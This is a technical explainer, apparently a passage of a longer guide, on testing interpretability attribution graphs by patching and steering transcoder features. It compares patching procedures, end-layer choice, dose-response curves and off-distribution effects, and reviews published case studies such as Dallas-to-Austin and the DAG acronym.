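Two details of the format are easy to get wrong. The last entry is the new activation itself, not a steering factor. To apply a factor of −4 to a feature with activation 6, the user must enter −24. `get_activations` returns the original activations needed for this calculation. Positions start at 0 with the marker that opens the text, so "Dallas" is at position 9 in "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Counting from "Fact" as 0 would give 8 and put the change on "containing".

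According to Hanna and colleagues, the library uses iterative patching by default, but Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching to validate their graphs. Anyone who copies the basic example is therefore running a different experiment from that validation. The library also offers constrained patching, which Hanna and colleagues selected for the Dallas test, and a mode for direct effects.

Changes can also remain in place while the model generates several tokens. In their Spanish example, Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position except the opening marker, and kept suppressing them throughout the continuation.

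Whether a researcher has to deal with cross-layer writes can depend on the model. The package page for version 0.5.0, which credits Hanna and colleagues, lists both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma-2 (2B) and Llama-3.2 (1B), only per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, and only a CLT for GPT-OSS (20B). Gemma-3 also requires an experimental backend that is slower and may lack some functions. Users can intervene on Gemma-2 without writing code by selecting nodes in a graph on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, and clicking "Steer".

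## Choosing how far the change may spread

When a researcher changes a feature in the original model, the change can affect every later layer. Some of these effects follow the path the researcher traced in the graph, and others are unrelated to it. The researcher has to choose which later layers may respond, and the same change can appear to succeed or fail depending on that choice.

There are three common procedures. Constrained patching holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Iterative patching uses the transcoder to compute the reactions within a range of layers. Free propagation uses the original model to compute all the reactions.

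### An example to follow through all three

In this example, cross-layer feature A reads at layer 1. It writes 2 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2, both along the direction that feature B reads at layer 3, so B has activation 3. B adds 3 to feature C, which reads at layer 5. C gets another 2 from elsewhere, so its activation is 5. C raises the logit of the model's answer. According to the graph, ablating A should bring B to 0 and C to 2.

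Suppose the original model mostly works this way, and its layer-2 MLP writes its 1 toward B only because of what it reads from layer 1. But the graph is wrong about two details:

- The layer-3 MLP still writes 0.5 toward C when B is at 0.
- When A's write at layer 1 disappears, the layer-2 MLP adds 1 to C by a route that isn't in the graph.

The researcher doesn't know about either detail. A good test should reveal at least one of them.

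### Constrained patching

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a start layer and an end layer.
3. For each layer in this range, take the recorded MLP output and add the change in what the feature writes there.
4. Run the model again, but clamp the MLP outputs in the range to these edited values.
5. After the end layer, let the original MLPs compute their outputs as usual.
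6. Measure the later features and the output.

With layer 1 as the start and layer 2 as the end, A's writes disappear from both layers and B falls to 0. The layer-3 MLP then runs normally and writes 0.5, so C falls to 2.5 instead of the 2 implied by the graph. This difference shows that layer 3 responds a little differently from the transcoder. The test doesn't show the extra route through layer 2 because the researcher clamped that layer's output.

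This procedure tests only whether the layers after the range respond as the graph implies when we remove these writes and nothing else. It prevents the MLPs inside the range from reacting to the removal. Clamping also avoids the double counting described earlier.

No single run measures the feature's whole effect. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of an intervention on a layer-1 feature with an end layer of 5. The change will alter features that read at layer 3, but the clamped outputs of layers 4 and 5 will overwrite at least some of the consequences. Ending the intervention earlier lets those consequences develop, but may leave some of the feature's own writes in place.

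### Iterative patching

1. Record an ordinary run, as before.
2. At the first layer in the range, set the feature to its new value and decode the features into an MLP output, with the recorded reconstruction error added back.
3. Use the resulting residual stream as the input to the next layer, and apply the transcoder's encoder to get new activations for the features there.
4. Decode these features, together with the edited feature's writes to that layer, and continue to the end of the range.
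5. Put the resulting residual stream back into the original model and let it compute the remaining layers.

The features get new activations at each layer, so a feature that was off in the original run can switch on. In the example, with a range of layers 1 to 4, B falls to 0 and writes nothing, so C falls to exactly 2.

The apparent perfect agreement with the graph is little evidence about the original model, because the transcoder that produced the graph also computed the reactions in layers 1 to 4. The test did not let the original MLPs in those layers respond, so it missed both of the graph's mistakes. Iterative patching accounts for all the effects of a change only "according to the replacement model", as Ameisen and colleagues put it. It is useful for working out what the transcoder implies about a large change, including which features cross their thresholds, which the linear edges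 can't show.

Iterative patching can also accumulate errors. Each layer has to encode the residual stream into features and decode them again, and the next layer starts from the result. If each layer passed on only 90% of the change correctly, about 43% would be left after eight layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider the method less suitable for validating a graph's edges, although it includes more of a feature's effects.

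### Free propagation

1. Run the original model on the prompt and calculate the feature's activation.
2. Run the model again up to the feature's layer and add the change to the MLP output there.
3. Let the original model recompute everything that follows, including attention patterns and normalization.
4. Compare the output with that of the ordinary run.

In the example, the researcher removes only A's write at layer 1. The layer-2 MLP then stops writing toward B, which falls to 0, and adds 1 to C through the route missing from the graph. Layer 3 contributes its 0.5, so C ends at 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

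| Procedure | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 5 |
| What the graph implies | 0 | 2 |
| Constrained patching, layers 1 to 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Constrained patching, layers 1 to 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Iterative patching, layers 1 to 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Free propagation from layer 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

Free propagation is the right way to find out how a change affects the model's behavior, because the whole model can respond to the change. It is less helpful for testing a path, because a researcher who sees C at 3.5 instead of 2 can't tell whether B's effect on C is weaker than the graph implied or whether something else pushed C back up. The errors could also cancel. If the unknown route had subtracted 0.5 instead of adding 1, C would have ended at 2, and the graph would have appeared exactly right.

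*DifFRACT* describes scaling a feature in an image generator at every position and every generation step, while the rest of the model runs as usual. The graphs cover 16 of the model's blocks, but the change also passes through 41 others before it reaches the final image. If the image changes as expected, the feature does influence that aspect of the image, but the influence may have passed through the 41 blocks outside the graphs.

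*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes setting transcoder features to chosen values at particular layers and positions while the model runs. It also judges its interventions by the model's output, and the same limitation applies.

### What the end layer makes certain

In the table's second row for constrained patching, C stayed at 5 even though B fell to 0. B fell because its activation is a measurement of the residual stream at layer 3, which no longer contained A's writes. But the researcher had clamped the output of the layer-3 MLP, which still included the 3 that B contributed in the original run, so C didn't change.

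The end layer therefore determines which MLPs can react to the intervention. With an end layer of 1, all the MLPs after layer 1 can react, and the procedure is the same as free propagation except that attention is frozen. No MLP can react if the end layer is the model's last layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that clamping all the MLP outputs wouldn't test any hypothesis about how the model responds.

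We can calculate what happens inside the clamped range without running the model at all. Suppose a researcher changes a source feature $s$ from activation $a$ to $a'$ and measures a target feature $t$. If every layer from the source up to the target is clamped, and attention and normalization are frozen, the target's pre-activation changes by

$$\Delta h_t = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (a'-a)\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} = (a'-a)\, w_{s\to t}$$

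The same sum defined the edge. For an ablation, $a' = 0$ and the target changes by $-a\,w_{s\to t}$, the edge weight with its sign reversed. The experiment would produce this change even if the original model's MLPs worked quite differently from the transcoder.

Lindsey and colleagues used constrained patching in their experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They acknowledge that direct effects before the end layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph, so this agreement provides only trivial validation. Only effects after the end layer can disagree with the graph, and they describe two ways this can happen. A direct effect in the graph may be real but too small to overcome other mechanisms missing from the graph. Or an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the original model, because the model never used that intermediate step.

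In a chain where A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token, Ameisen and colleagues say inhibiting A gives the effect on B "for free". The real test is whether C and the token respond. If a published diagram shows five supernodes falling as expected, a reader needs to know the end layer to judge how many of those results could have come out differently.

This is also partly why Lindsey and colleagues rank effects on the model's output highest, since they regard outputs as free of these artifacts. That is true only if the end layer leaves enough of the model free to respond. A logit is also a node in the graph, and its incoming edges are linear too. If a researcher clamped all the MLPs and froze attention and normalization, the change in the logit would have to match the source's direct edge to it. A change in the output is strong evidence when it had to pass through unclamped MLPs,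 which could have responded differently.

In a simple chain, the best end layer is the one just before the first intermediate feature. Ending there removes as many of the source's writes as possible while still letting the intermediate feature's MLP respond. In the example this is layer 2, because B reads at layer 3 and the layer-3 MLP passes B's effect to later layers.

Real supernodes make the choice harder because their features are spread over many layers. In the Texas-to-California test, Hanna and colleagues clamped layers 16 to 21 of Gemma-2, which has 26 layers, numbered from 0. Only the last four MLPs could react to the change, so any step that the graph places in layers 16 to 21 could not pass on a knock-on effect.

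### A sweep over end layers

Researchers can also test a graph's claim by moving the end layer and watching how the effect changes. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the word "Analytics" in the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group. In their graph, the Analytics features promote the answer "DAG" mostly through features for saying "A" as the second letter, saying "DA" and saying "DAG". These features are all at layer 13 or later.

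From this, the researchers predicted how the effect of suppressing an Analytics feature should depend on the intervention's end layer, with the start fixed at layer 1. While the end layer is early, moving it later removes more of the feature's writes, so the effect on the answer should grow. It should then level off before layer 13, when most of the writes that matter are gone and the intermediate features can still respond to their absence.

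From layer 13 on, the effect should shrink because the clamped outputs now include the intermediate features' contributions from the original run. The model therefore still receives the push toward "DAG" that the intervention was supposed to remove. When the range covers all the intermediate features, the indirect effect should be nearly gone. A small effect could remain because the graph also has a direct edge from the Analytics features to the answer, through attention alone.

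The researchers then ran the sweep for each Analytics feature, using a large steering factor. They plotted the results but didn't score how closely the curves matched the prediction.

Any indirect effect must disappear once all the MLPs are clamped, so the effect would decline toward the last layer even if the graph were wrong. The informative part is where the decline begins. If the effect fell sharply at layer 8, the Analytics features would probably depend on some earlier step that the graph doesn't show. If it stayed at full strength through layer 16, the features for saying "A" and "DA" would seem to matter less than the graph implies. An intervention at a single end layer can't distinguish these cases.

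### Frozen or responsive attention

The end layer controls only the MLPs. A change in the residual stream can also alter which positions the attention heads attend to and how much the normalization step rescales the stream. The researcher has to decide separately whether to hold these at their recorded values or let them change.

Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns frozen in their interventions. They had built the graph from the recorded patterns, so freezing them tests the graph's claims under the same conditions. However, an unmodified model would recompute its attention patterns after an intervention. The frozen runs leave out this effect, so they don't show how the model would really behave.

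This choice can make a large difference. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after another "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The researchers chose a set of attention heads and changed the calculation of where those heads attend by removing features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. The model then predicted generic aunt names.

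To get this result, they had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They attribute the difference to later heads, which they say normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally". They report this in a footnote about one prompt and leave a closer study for later, so the result shows that compensation can matter but not how often it does.

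Normalization can hide an effect in a similar way. Suppose the residual stream at the last layer is (3, 4) and normalization divides it by its length, which is 5. If the answer's logit is the second number after normalization, it is 0.8. Removing a feature that contributed 2 to the second number leaves (3, 2). With the normalization factor frozen at 5, the logit falls to 0.4. If the model recomputes the factor, it divides by the new, shorter length of about 3.6, and the logit falls only to 0.55.

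This happens in real models too. When an individual attention head is ablated, the rest of the model often makes up for part of the lost direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes possibly 30% of this self-repair to the normalization factor alone. The share could be different for transcoder features, but Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes a related problem. When they compared perturbations in the local replacement model and the original, the sizes of the effects often differed much more than the directions. They think this may be because the replacement model's normalization can't adjust to the perturbation.

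Running the same intervention both ways helps to separate the graph's claims from the model's compensation:

| Effect with attention and normalization frozen | Effect when they respond | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | About as large | Attention and normalization matter little for this change |
| Large | Much smaller | The model compensates for the change |
| Small | Large | The feature mainly affects where the model attends, or how the stream is rescaled |

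If the frozen and responsive runs give different results, a third run with frozen attention and responsive normalization will show whether attention or normalization is responsible. If the effect is large in the frozen run but small in the responsive one, the path traced in the graph may well be real, but the model's answer depends on it less than the frozen run suggested. The opposite result suggests that the graph leaves something out.

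### Choosing the end layer after seeing the results

Ameisen and colleagues typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect. In the acronym study, this meant the end layer that most suppressed the answer's logit. They acknowledge that their graphs give much more detailed predictions than such tests can check.

Suppose an irrelevant change has a 5% chance, at each end layer, of suppressing the logit enough to look like a success. The 18-layer research model has 17 MLPs, so there are up to 17 end layers to try. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Neighboring end layers usually give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

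Choosing the end layer that gives the largest effect also discards evidence. As the Analytics example shows, a graph implies where the effect should be largest and how it should change afterwards. An effect that peaks at the wrong layer is a failed prediction, but a researcher who reports only the peak will count it as a success. This choice also makes supernodes harder to compare. If one has an end layer of 6 and another an end layer of 12, the difference between their effects may come from the layer ranges rather than the features.

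The simplest remedy is to choose the end layer from the graph before running any interventions, and to publish the whole sweep of end layers alongside the chosen result. Researchers who search for the best end layer should run the same search for the control features.

A fixed rule also works when there are too many features to consider individually. In a separate evaluation, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in their graphs over the same short range, from the feature's own layer to two layers later. They call this range arbitrary, but using it for every feature meant they couldn't tune it to make individual effects look larger. However, the direct effects on target features in the next three layers couldn't disagree with the graph, so those pairs should be scored separately from pairs further apart.

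## Choosing the strength and reading a dose-response curve

Published experiments that test whether a model uses a feature seldom stop at setting it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the feature groups in their Dallas graph by setting them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues say they often had to do this before the model's predictions changed meaningfully, and they call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven".

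One strong intervention shows only that the output can change. A dose-response curve plots the effect against the strength of the intervention, and its shape helps show whether the change happened the way the attribution graph describes.

### What a steering factor removes

A steering factor $M$ changes a feature's activation from $a$ to $Ma$, so it adds $(M-1)\,a\,d$ to the MLP output, where $d$ is the decoder vector. A factor of 0 subtracts the feature's original contribution once, −1 subtracts it twice, −5 six times and −10 eleven times. Going from −1 to −5 therefore triples the size of the intervention, even though the factor is five times as large.

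Negative factors also differ in kind from ablation. A transcoder never produces a negative activation because of JumpReLU, and the Texas feature is at 0 on text unrelated to Texas. Setting the feature to −8 pushes the residual stream away from Texas rather than only removing Texas from it.

The necessary strength varies widely even within one prompt. In the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the word "Group" with a factor of −1, which cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1% and made "ADA" the most likely answer at 85%. Applying the same factor to the features for saying "DA" had only a minor effect, and the single feature for saying "A" as the second letter needed −5. In their sweep over end layers, they steered the "Analytics" features at −10.

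The weak result for "DA" makes the strong result for "A" harder to interpret. In the graph, the "A" feature acts largely through the "DA" features, so intervening on it can at most switch them off by that route. But even reversing the "DA" features had little effect. So most of the effect at −5 must have come by another route, unless the original model responds to "DA" differently from the transcoder or the reversal missed part of the "DA" step. The graph does contain another route, because the "A" features also feed the features for saying "DAG". Measuring the "DA" features and the features for saying "DAG" at each strength would show which route produced the effect.

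### Why ablation may not be enough

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features play the roles shown in the graph, but that the interventions only partly capture those roles. This could be because, as described earlier, a single feature often supplies only part of a step and no single end layer captures its whole effect.

We can work out how much overcompensation this would justify. If an intervention reaches a fraction $f$ of the mechanism and the effects are linear, a factor of $M$ removes $(1-M)f$ of the whole. Cancelling all of it requires

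$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{f}$$

| Share of the mechanism the intervention reaches | Factor that cancels the whole mechanism |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| 1/2 | −1 |
| 1/3 | −2 |
| 1/6 | −5 |
| 1/11 | −10 |

If it takes a factor of −5 to cancel a step, the chosen features should account for only about a sixth of it. If the graph shows them supplying half of the target's input, a factor of −1 should be enough, and a researcher who needs −5 has to look for another explanation.

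Each possible source of incompleteness can be tested separately. If the researcher left similar features out of the supernode, adding them should bring the required factor closer to 0. If the missing part is in the transcoder's error, using a transcoder with smaller errors should reduce the overcompensation required.

The share lost to the end layer can be calculated from the decoder vectors. In the earlier example of a feature with writes worth 2, 2 and 1 to a target, an intervention covering only the first two writes reaches 80% of the edge. A factor of −0.25 would compensate for the missing 20%, so the missing write could not explain the need for a factor of −5.

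Ablation can also have little effect for reasons other than incompleteness. Ameisen and colleagues mention that initially inactive components could counteract a perturbation. To test this, a researcher can list the features that switch on after the ablation, then repeat the ablation with those features held at zero. If the effect is larger the second time, those features were counteracting the ablation.

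The answer may also have a large lead. In the acronym prompt, "DAG" has a probability of 99.2%, which puts it 4.8 logits ahead of all other tokens combined. An ablation that lowered its logit by 1 would only reduce the probability to about 97.9%, and the model would still answer "DAG". This lead can't explain the weak result for the "A" feature, though, because the logit itself barely changed in that case.

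All these explanations assume that the graph is right. It may also be that the features hardly matter, and that a large enough push changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use. We can't rule this out from the final strength alone.

### The antonym-to-synonym swap

Researchers often need unusually high values when they add features, too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three prompts, a group of antonym features was active in the model's middle layers at the last token. The researchers suppressed this group and, at the same layer and position, activated synonym features they had found with an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". The model then gave a suitable synonym in the language of each prompt.

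This result came from setting the synonym features to 6 times their activation on the synonym prompt. The synonym overtook the antonym at about 4 times that activation in all three languages.

The similar crossover points fit the claim that the three languages share one mechanism for choosing between antonyms and synonyms. On their own they are fairly weak evidence, because the researchers added the same features each time. If an arbitrary intervention of that size disrupted the model, it might well do so at a similar dose in every language. But disruption would be unlikely to produce the right word in both French and Chinese, so the content of the answers is better evidence than the similarity of the doses.

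It is less clear why the swap needed 4 times the normal activation. The normal activation is enough on the synonym prompt, but the word "synonym" may also support the answer through features outside the group. The antonym prompt lacks that support, and its word for "opposite" may still favor the antonym. By the arithmetic above, a group carrying a quarter of the synonym signal would need 4 times its normal activation. In that case, the synonym's logit should already rise at 1, 2 and 3 times the normal activation. If nothing happened until 3.5 times and the answer then changed abruptly, we should suspect that the intervention had triggered something else.

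The dose needed can be informative. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with other places, they needed larger injections for places that aren't US states. They suggest that the features for these places may fit less naturally into the circuit. A simpler possibility is that these features were weaker on the prompts they came from, so the same multiple added a smaller vector. Comparing the lengths of the added vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

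### Designing the curve

A suppression curve might use factors of 2, 1.5, 1.1, 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0, −1, −2, −5 and −10. The factor of 1 should change nothing, so it checks the code. The factors close to 1 test the graph where its linear edges should be most accurate. If the direct edge from a source to a target is 5, multiplying the source's activation by 0.9 should reduce the target's pre-activation by 0.5.

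Amplifying the feature as well as suppressing it helps to separate a specific effect from damage. A feature that promotes the answer should raise its logit when amplified and lower it when suppressed, whereas a disruptive push may lower the logit in both directions. If $E(\delta)$ is the change in the logit when the factor is $1+\delta$, the part that depends on direction is

$$\frac{E(\delta) - E(-\delta)}{2}$$

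Suppose amplifying the feature raises the logit by 1.0 and suppressing it by the same amount lowers the logit by 1.4. The directional part is 1.2, and the remaining −0.2 is common to both interventions. If both interventions had lowered the logit by 2, the directional part would be zero.

Steering factors are poor units for comparing experiments. A factor of −5 is a small push for a weakly active feature and a large one for a strongly active feature, and a multiple of the activation on another prompt is a different unit again. It helps to report the length of the added vector relative to the residual stream $x$ at that point:

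$$r = \frac{|M-1|\,a\,\lVert d\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

With an activation of 4, a decoder vector of length 1.5 and a residual stream of length 60, ablation gives $r = 0.1$. A factor of −5 gives 0.6, and −10 gives 1.1, which means the added vector is longer than the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues used a similar scale to compare types of transcoder, because one of their error measures was sensitive to the size of the perturbation. They adjusted each perturbation in layer 5 so that it changed layer 6 by a constant proportion of its magnitude.

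The experiment should also apply the same doses along a comparison direction, such as the decoder vector of an unrelated feature, with the same length and at the same layers and token position. A random direction may be too weak a comparison because, as Ameisen and colleagues note, it may fall into dimensions where the model is relatively inactive.

Researchers should measure the curve on several prompts and plot each one separately. If the curves for ten prompts each change abruptly at a different factor between −1 and −10, their average will look like a gradual change, even though none of the individual curves changes gradually.

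The later features should be measured at each dose, along with the output. If the graph correctly shows a feature acting through an intermediate step, that step should begin to change at the same dose as the output or a lower one.

### Reading the shape

Here are invented results for suppressing the Texas features on the Dallas prompt. Austin's lead is its logit minus the highest logit of any other token.

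| Factor | "Say Austin" features | "Say a capital" features | Austin's lead | Austin's lead, comparison direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 70% | 100% | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| −1 | 40% | 99% | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| −2 | 10% | 98% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| −5 | 0% | 90% | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| −10 | 0% | 25% | −3.0 | −2.5 |

The rows from 0 to −2 are much better evidence for the graph than the row at −10, even though the model still answers Austin in them and changes its answer only at −10. From 0 to −2, the predicted step and Austin's lead fall together while everything else stays roughly constant. The row at −10 is the worst evidence because the features for saying a capital have collapsed too, and the unrelated direction does almost as much damage.

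The curve is a straight line down to a dose of −2, and each decrease of 1 lowers the lead by 0.8. This suggests that the stronger doses act by the same route as ablation. The straight line supports this only if the effect had to pass through unclamped MLPs, because a fully clamped run gives a straight line automatically.

Between −2 and −5, the lead levels off at 2.3 logits because the "say Austin" features have reached zero and can't fall further. This suggests that about 2.3 logits of the lead don't depend on that step, perhaps because of the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The researcher should check for leveling off in logits, because probabilities also level off near 0 and 1.

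Some curves stay flat and then change abruptly. This threshold can be part of the mechanism, as when an intermediate feature switches off once its input gets too low. It can also appear only in the output text, if the answer's lead shrinks steadily until another token overtakes it. If the output jumps while the intermediate features don't change, the effect didn't come through them.

Two doses are not enough to detect a threshold. For the acronym's "A" feature, the change at −5 is three times as large as at −1, so if the effect is linear, a drop of 0.2 logits at −1 would become 0.6 at −5. A much larger drop would suggest a threshold, and a third dose, such as −3, would help locate it.

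A curve can also reverse, so that the answer's logit first falls and then rises as suppression gets stronger. This could happen if stronger suppression switches off another feature that was inhibiting the answer. To check this, the researcher can look for features that begin to change at the turning point and repeat the run while holding them at their original values.

At very large doses, the text usually breaks down altogether. Normalization gives one reason to expect this. If the added vector is at right angles to the residual stream and $r$ times as long, rescaling the total to its original length shrinks everything else to

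$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

of its former size. That is 71% when $r=1$, 45% when $r=2$ and 20% when $r=5$. Information about grammar, language and topic fades along with the information under study. As $r$ grows further, the normalized stream approaches the direction of the added vector, whatever the prompt was, so the curve can level off for reasons unrelated to the circuit.

Subtler damage to the model can look like a successful intervention. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, from 2024, reports curves for steering factors from −5 to 5 on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures social bias. Steering a "Neutrality and impartiality" feature reduced the overall bias score, but it also reduced accuracy. Choosing more answers at random could also lower the bias score, so the lower score doesn't establish that the feature made the model more impartial. Accuracy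 stayed largely unchanged for most of the other features, so steering at those strengths doesn't always reduce it.

### Pushing the model outside its normal range

Training shapes how a model responds to the activations that occur in ordinary text. Activations that don't occur there are off-distribution, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works. A feature at 10 times its highest usual value is off-distribution, and so is a negative value, judged by the values the transcoder produces. A combination of features, such as strong California features on the word "Dallas", can be off-distribution even when each value is normal.

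Connections that normally have no effect can start to matter when an intervention is large. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that clearly seems to promote the number 15, but whose most strongly promoted tokens also include "gag" and "duty". They believe these extra connections are irrelevant in practice, because "duty" is very unlikely to be a plausible next word when the feature is active. At 10 times the normal activation, however, the feature promotes "duty" 10 times as strongly, which may be enough to affect the output.

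The same problem affects connections between features, some of which are spurious. Ameisen and colleagues call these interference weights and attribute them to the model packing many features into the same space. For a sample of 1,000 features from the transcoder of their 18-layer model, they compared the weights with the features' activity over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together. They treat this as suggestive, since the sample of text may have missed rare cases that use those connections. But a researcher who injects a feature into a prompt where it doesn't belong could activate such a connection for the first time.

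A small calculation shows how this could produce a convincing crossover. Suppose a researcher injects some synonym features at a multiple $k$, and the route in the graph adds $k$ logits to the synonym's lead. The features also send an input of $6k$ to a unit that outputs nothing below 20 and adds one logit for each point of input above 20. In ordinary text, this input never exceeds 12, so the unit doesn't affect how the model chooses synonyms.

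If the synonym starts 6 logits behind, the path in the graph should bring it level at $k=6$. It draws level at about $k=3.7$ instead, because the silent unit switches on at $k=3.3$ and quickly closes the gap. The model produces the predicted output, but partly through a path it never normally uses.

To check whether a dose pushes the model outside its normal range, researchers can record how strongly each feature and neuron activates over a large sample of ordinary text, then count how many exceed that range at each dose. An effect that appears within the normal range is much safer to interpret. If an effect appears only outside it, researchers can look for a prompt on which the feature naturally reaches a high value and see whether the model behaves the same way.

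### Attributing the effect of a finite dose

To measure how much unusual activations contributed to the result, the researcher has to divide the change in the output among the units that carried it. Counting the activations doesn't show their contribution.

The common shortcut is to use the curve's slope at the starting point. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes attribution as a first-order Taylor approximation to the causal relationship between activations and outputs. OpenAI uses it to find features that are likely to cause a behavior, by comparing their attributions on completions that show the behavior and completions that don't. The method suits this screening, but it can't detect a unit that switches on only at a higher dose, because that unit's slope is zero at the start.

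Attribution over a finite dose adds up the slopes along the way. If $L$ is the logit lead and $z_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, the contribution of that unit between a dose of 0 and a dose of $k$ is

$$C_i = \int_0^k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{dz_i}{ds}\,ds$$

Here $s$ is the dose at each point along the way. The first factor is how much the lead depends on the unit at that point, and the second is how fast the unit responds to the dose. If the units cover every separate route from the intervention to the output, their contributions add up to the total change.

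In the synonym example at $k=4$, the route in the graph contributes 4 logits. The silent unit receives an input of 24 and contributes another 4, so the lead changes by 8. The slope at the starting point predicts a change of only 4, all through the route in the graph. The integral attributes half of the change to each route, so half of the effect came from a unit that is inactive in ordinary text.

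Researchers would approximate the integral by measuring the slopes at a series of doses. Too few steps can miss part of a sudden change. With slopes measured at the midpoints of 8 equal steps, the silent unit's contribution comes out as 3 instead of 4, while 40 steps give 4.2. If the contributions don't add up to the measured change in the output, the researchers need smaller steps or have left out a route.

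## Suppressing features in published case studies

Anthropic researchers published five detailed suppression experiments in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues ran two on the 18-layer research model and one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Lindsey and colleagues ran two more on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models date from 2024–25, so the results may not hold for current models.

### An acronym with three branches

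The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has one branch each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each branch, the word's features promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, which in turn promote features for saying "DAG". The first two branches also meet at a supernode for saying "DA".

The edges show how strongly each word should affect that supernode. In Ameisen and colleagues' published graph, one of the supernode's features receives edges totaling about 0.16 from the "Digital" features, 0.25 from the "Analytics" features and −0.01 from the "Group" features. Suppressing the "Digital" or "Analytics" features should therefore weaken it, while suppressing the "Group" features should have little direct effect.

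The researchers set each word's features to −1 times their original values, with attention frozen. Each suppression weakened the letter features on the word's own branch, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "DA" supernode. The directions of these effects match the graph, but their sizes are harder to compare between words because each word had its own end layer.

If the graph is right, suppressing "Group" should make the model lose only the G and keep the D and the A in place. "DAM" (4%) and "DAN" (3%) fit this prediction, but "ADA", now the most likely output, starts with A instead of D. The caption describes the new outputs as other acronyms containing "DA", which is true but less specific than the graph's claim about letter positions.

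The supernode's label may be the problem. The tokens that the "DA" feature directly promotes include "da" (ranked first), "ada" (second), "dam" (sixth) and "dag" (tenth). So without the push toward G, the model's answer may partly reflect which tokens this feature promotes, although "DA" got only 2%. The researchers labeled the feature "_DA_", which allows a letter before the D, but they labeled the supernode "DA_", which doesn't. The branches in the graph can be right even if this label is inexact.

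### Two paths to basketball

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model's graph has a "sport" path and a "Michael Jordan" path. Suppressing either path lowered the basketball logit much more than it changed the other path. Suppressing the features for discussing basketball, which are between "Michael Jordan" and the answer in the graph, also had a large effect on the logit.

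We shouldn't expect the paths to be completely separate, because the graph has weak connections between them. One feature for discussing basketball receives edges totaling about 0.30 from the "Michael Jordan" features and 0.05 from the "sport" features, so suppressing "sport" should weaken that feature a little. Comparing the measured effects with these edges is a better test than checking whether the effect on the other path is zero.

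Word order also guarantees part of the result. Transformers like this one pass information only from earlier positions to later ones, and "sport" comes after "Jordan", so suppressing features at "sport" can't change features at "Jordan", even if the graph is wrong. Features at the last word, "of", can respond to both paths, so measuring them tests whether the paths are separate.

In the graph, the basketball features on the "Michael Jordan" path also have negative edges to "football", while the "sport" path promotes both sports. Suppressing "Michael Jordan" should therefore raise the "football" logit relative to "basketball", and suppressing "sport" should lower both. Measuring both logits would distinguish the paths better than measuring "basketball" alone, which should fall in either case.

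### Dallas without Texas

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the supernodes in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt one at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Both results match the graph.

They used a factor of −2 throughout. Lindsey and colleagues also report the model's most likely continuations:

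| Supernode suppressed | Most likely continuations |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%, Springfield 3% |
| Say a capital | Texas 76%, "located" 4%, Houston 3% |
| Texas | Nothing above 11%; Austin 6% |
| State | Austin 91% |

Suppressing "Dallas" makes the model name the capital of the wrong state, while suppressing "say a capital" makes it name the right state instead of its capital. A malfunctioning model would be unlikely to make two such different and sensible mistakes.

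The Texas row fits less well. Austin's probability dropped, as the graph predicts, but "say a capital" was still active, so we might expect another capital to take Austin's place, as happened when the researchers suppressed "Dallas". Instead, the leading continuations included "located" and "not". The "Dallas" features were still active in this run, and perhaps they conflicted with the strong suppression of "Texas". Suppressing both together would test this.

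Lindsey and colleagues call the effects on the model's predictions "semantically reasonable". That seems fair, but they made this judgment after seeing the answers. The graph implies that the model should name some other capital when "Dallas" is suppressed, but it gives no reason to expect Albany instead of, say, Denver.

### A diagnosis the prompt never mentions

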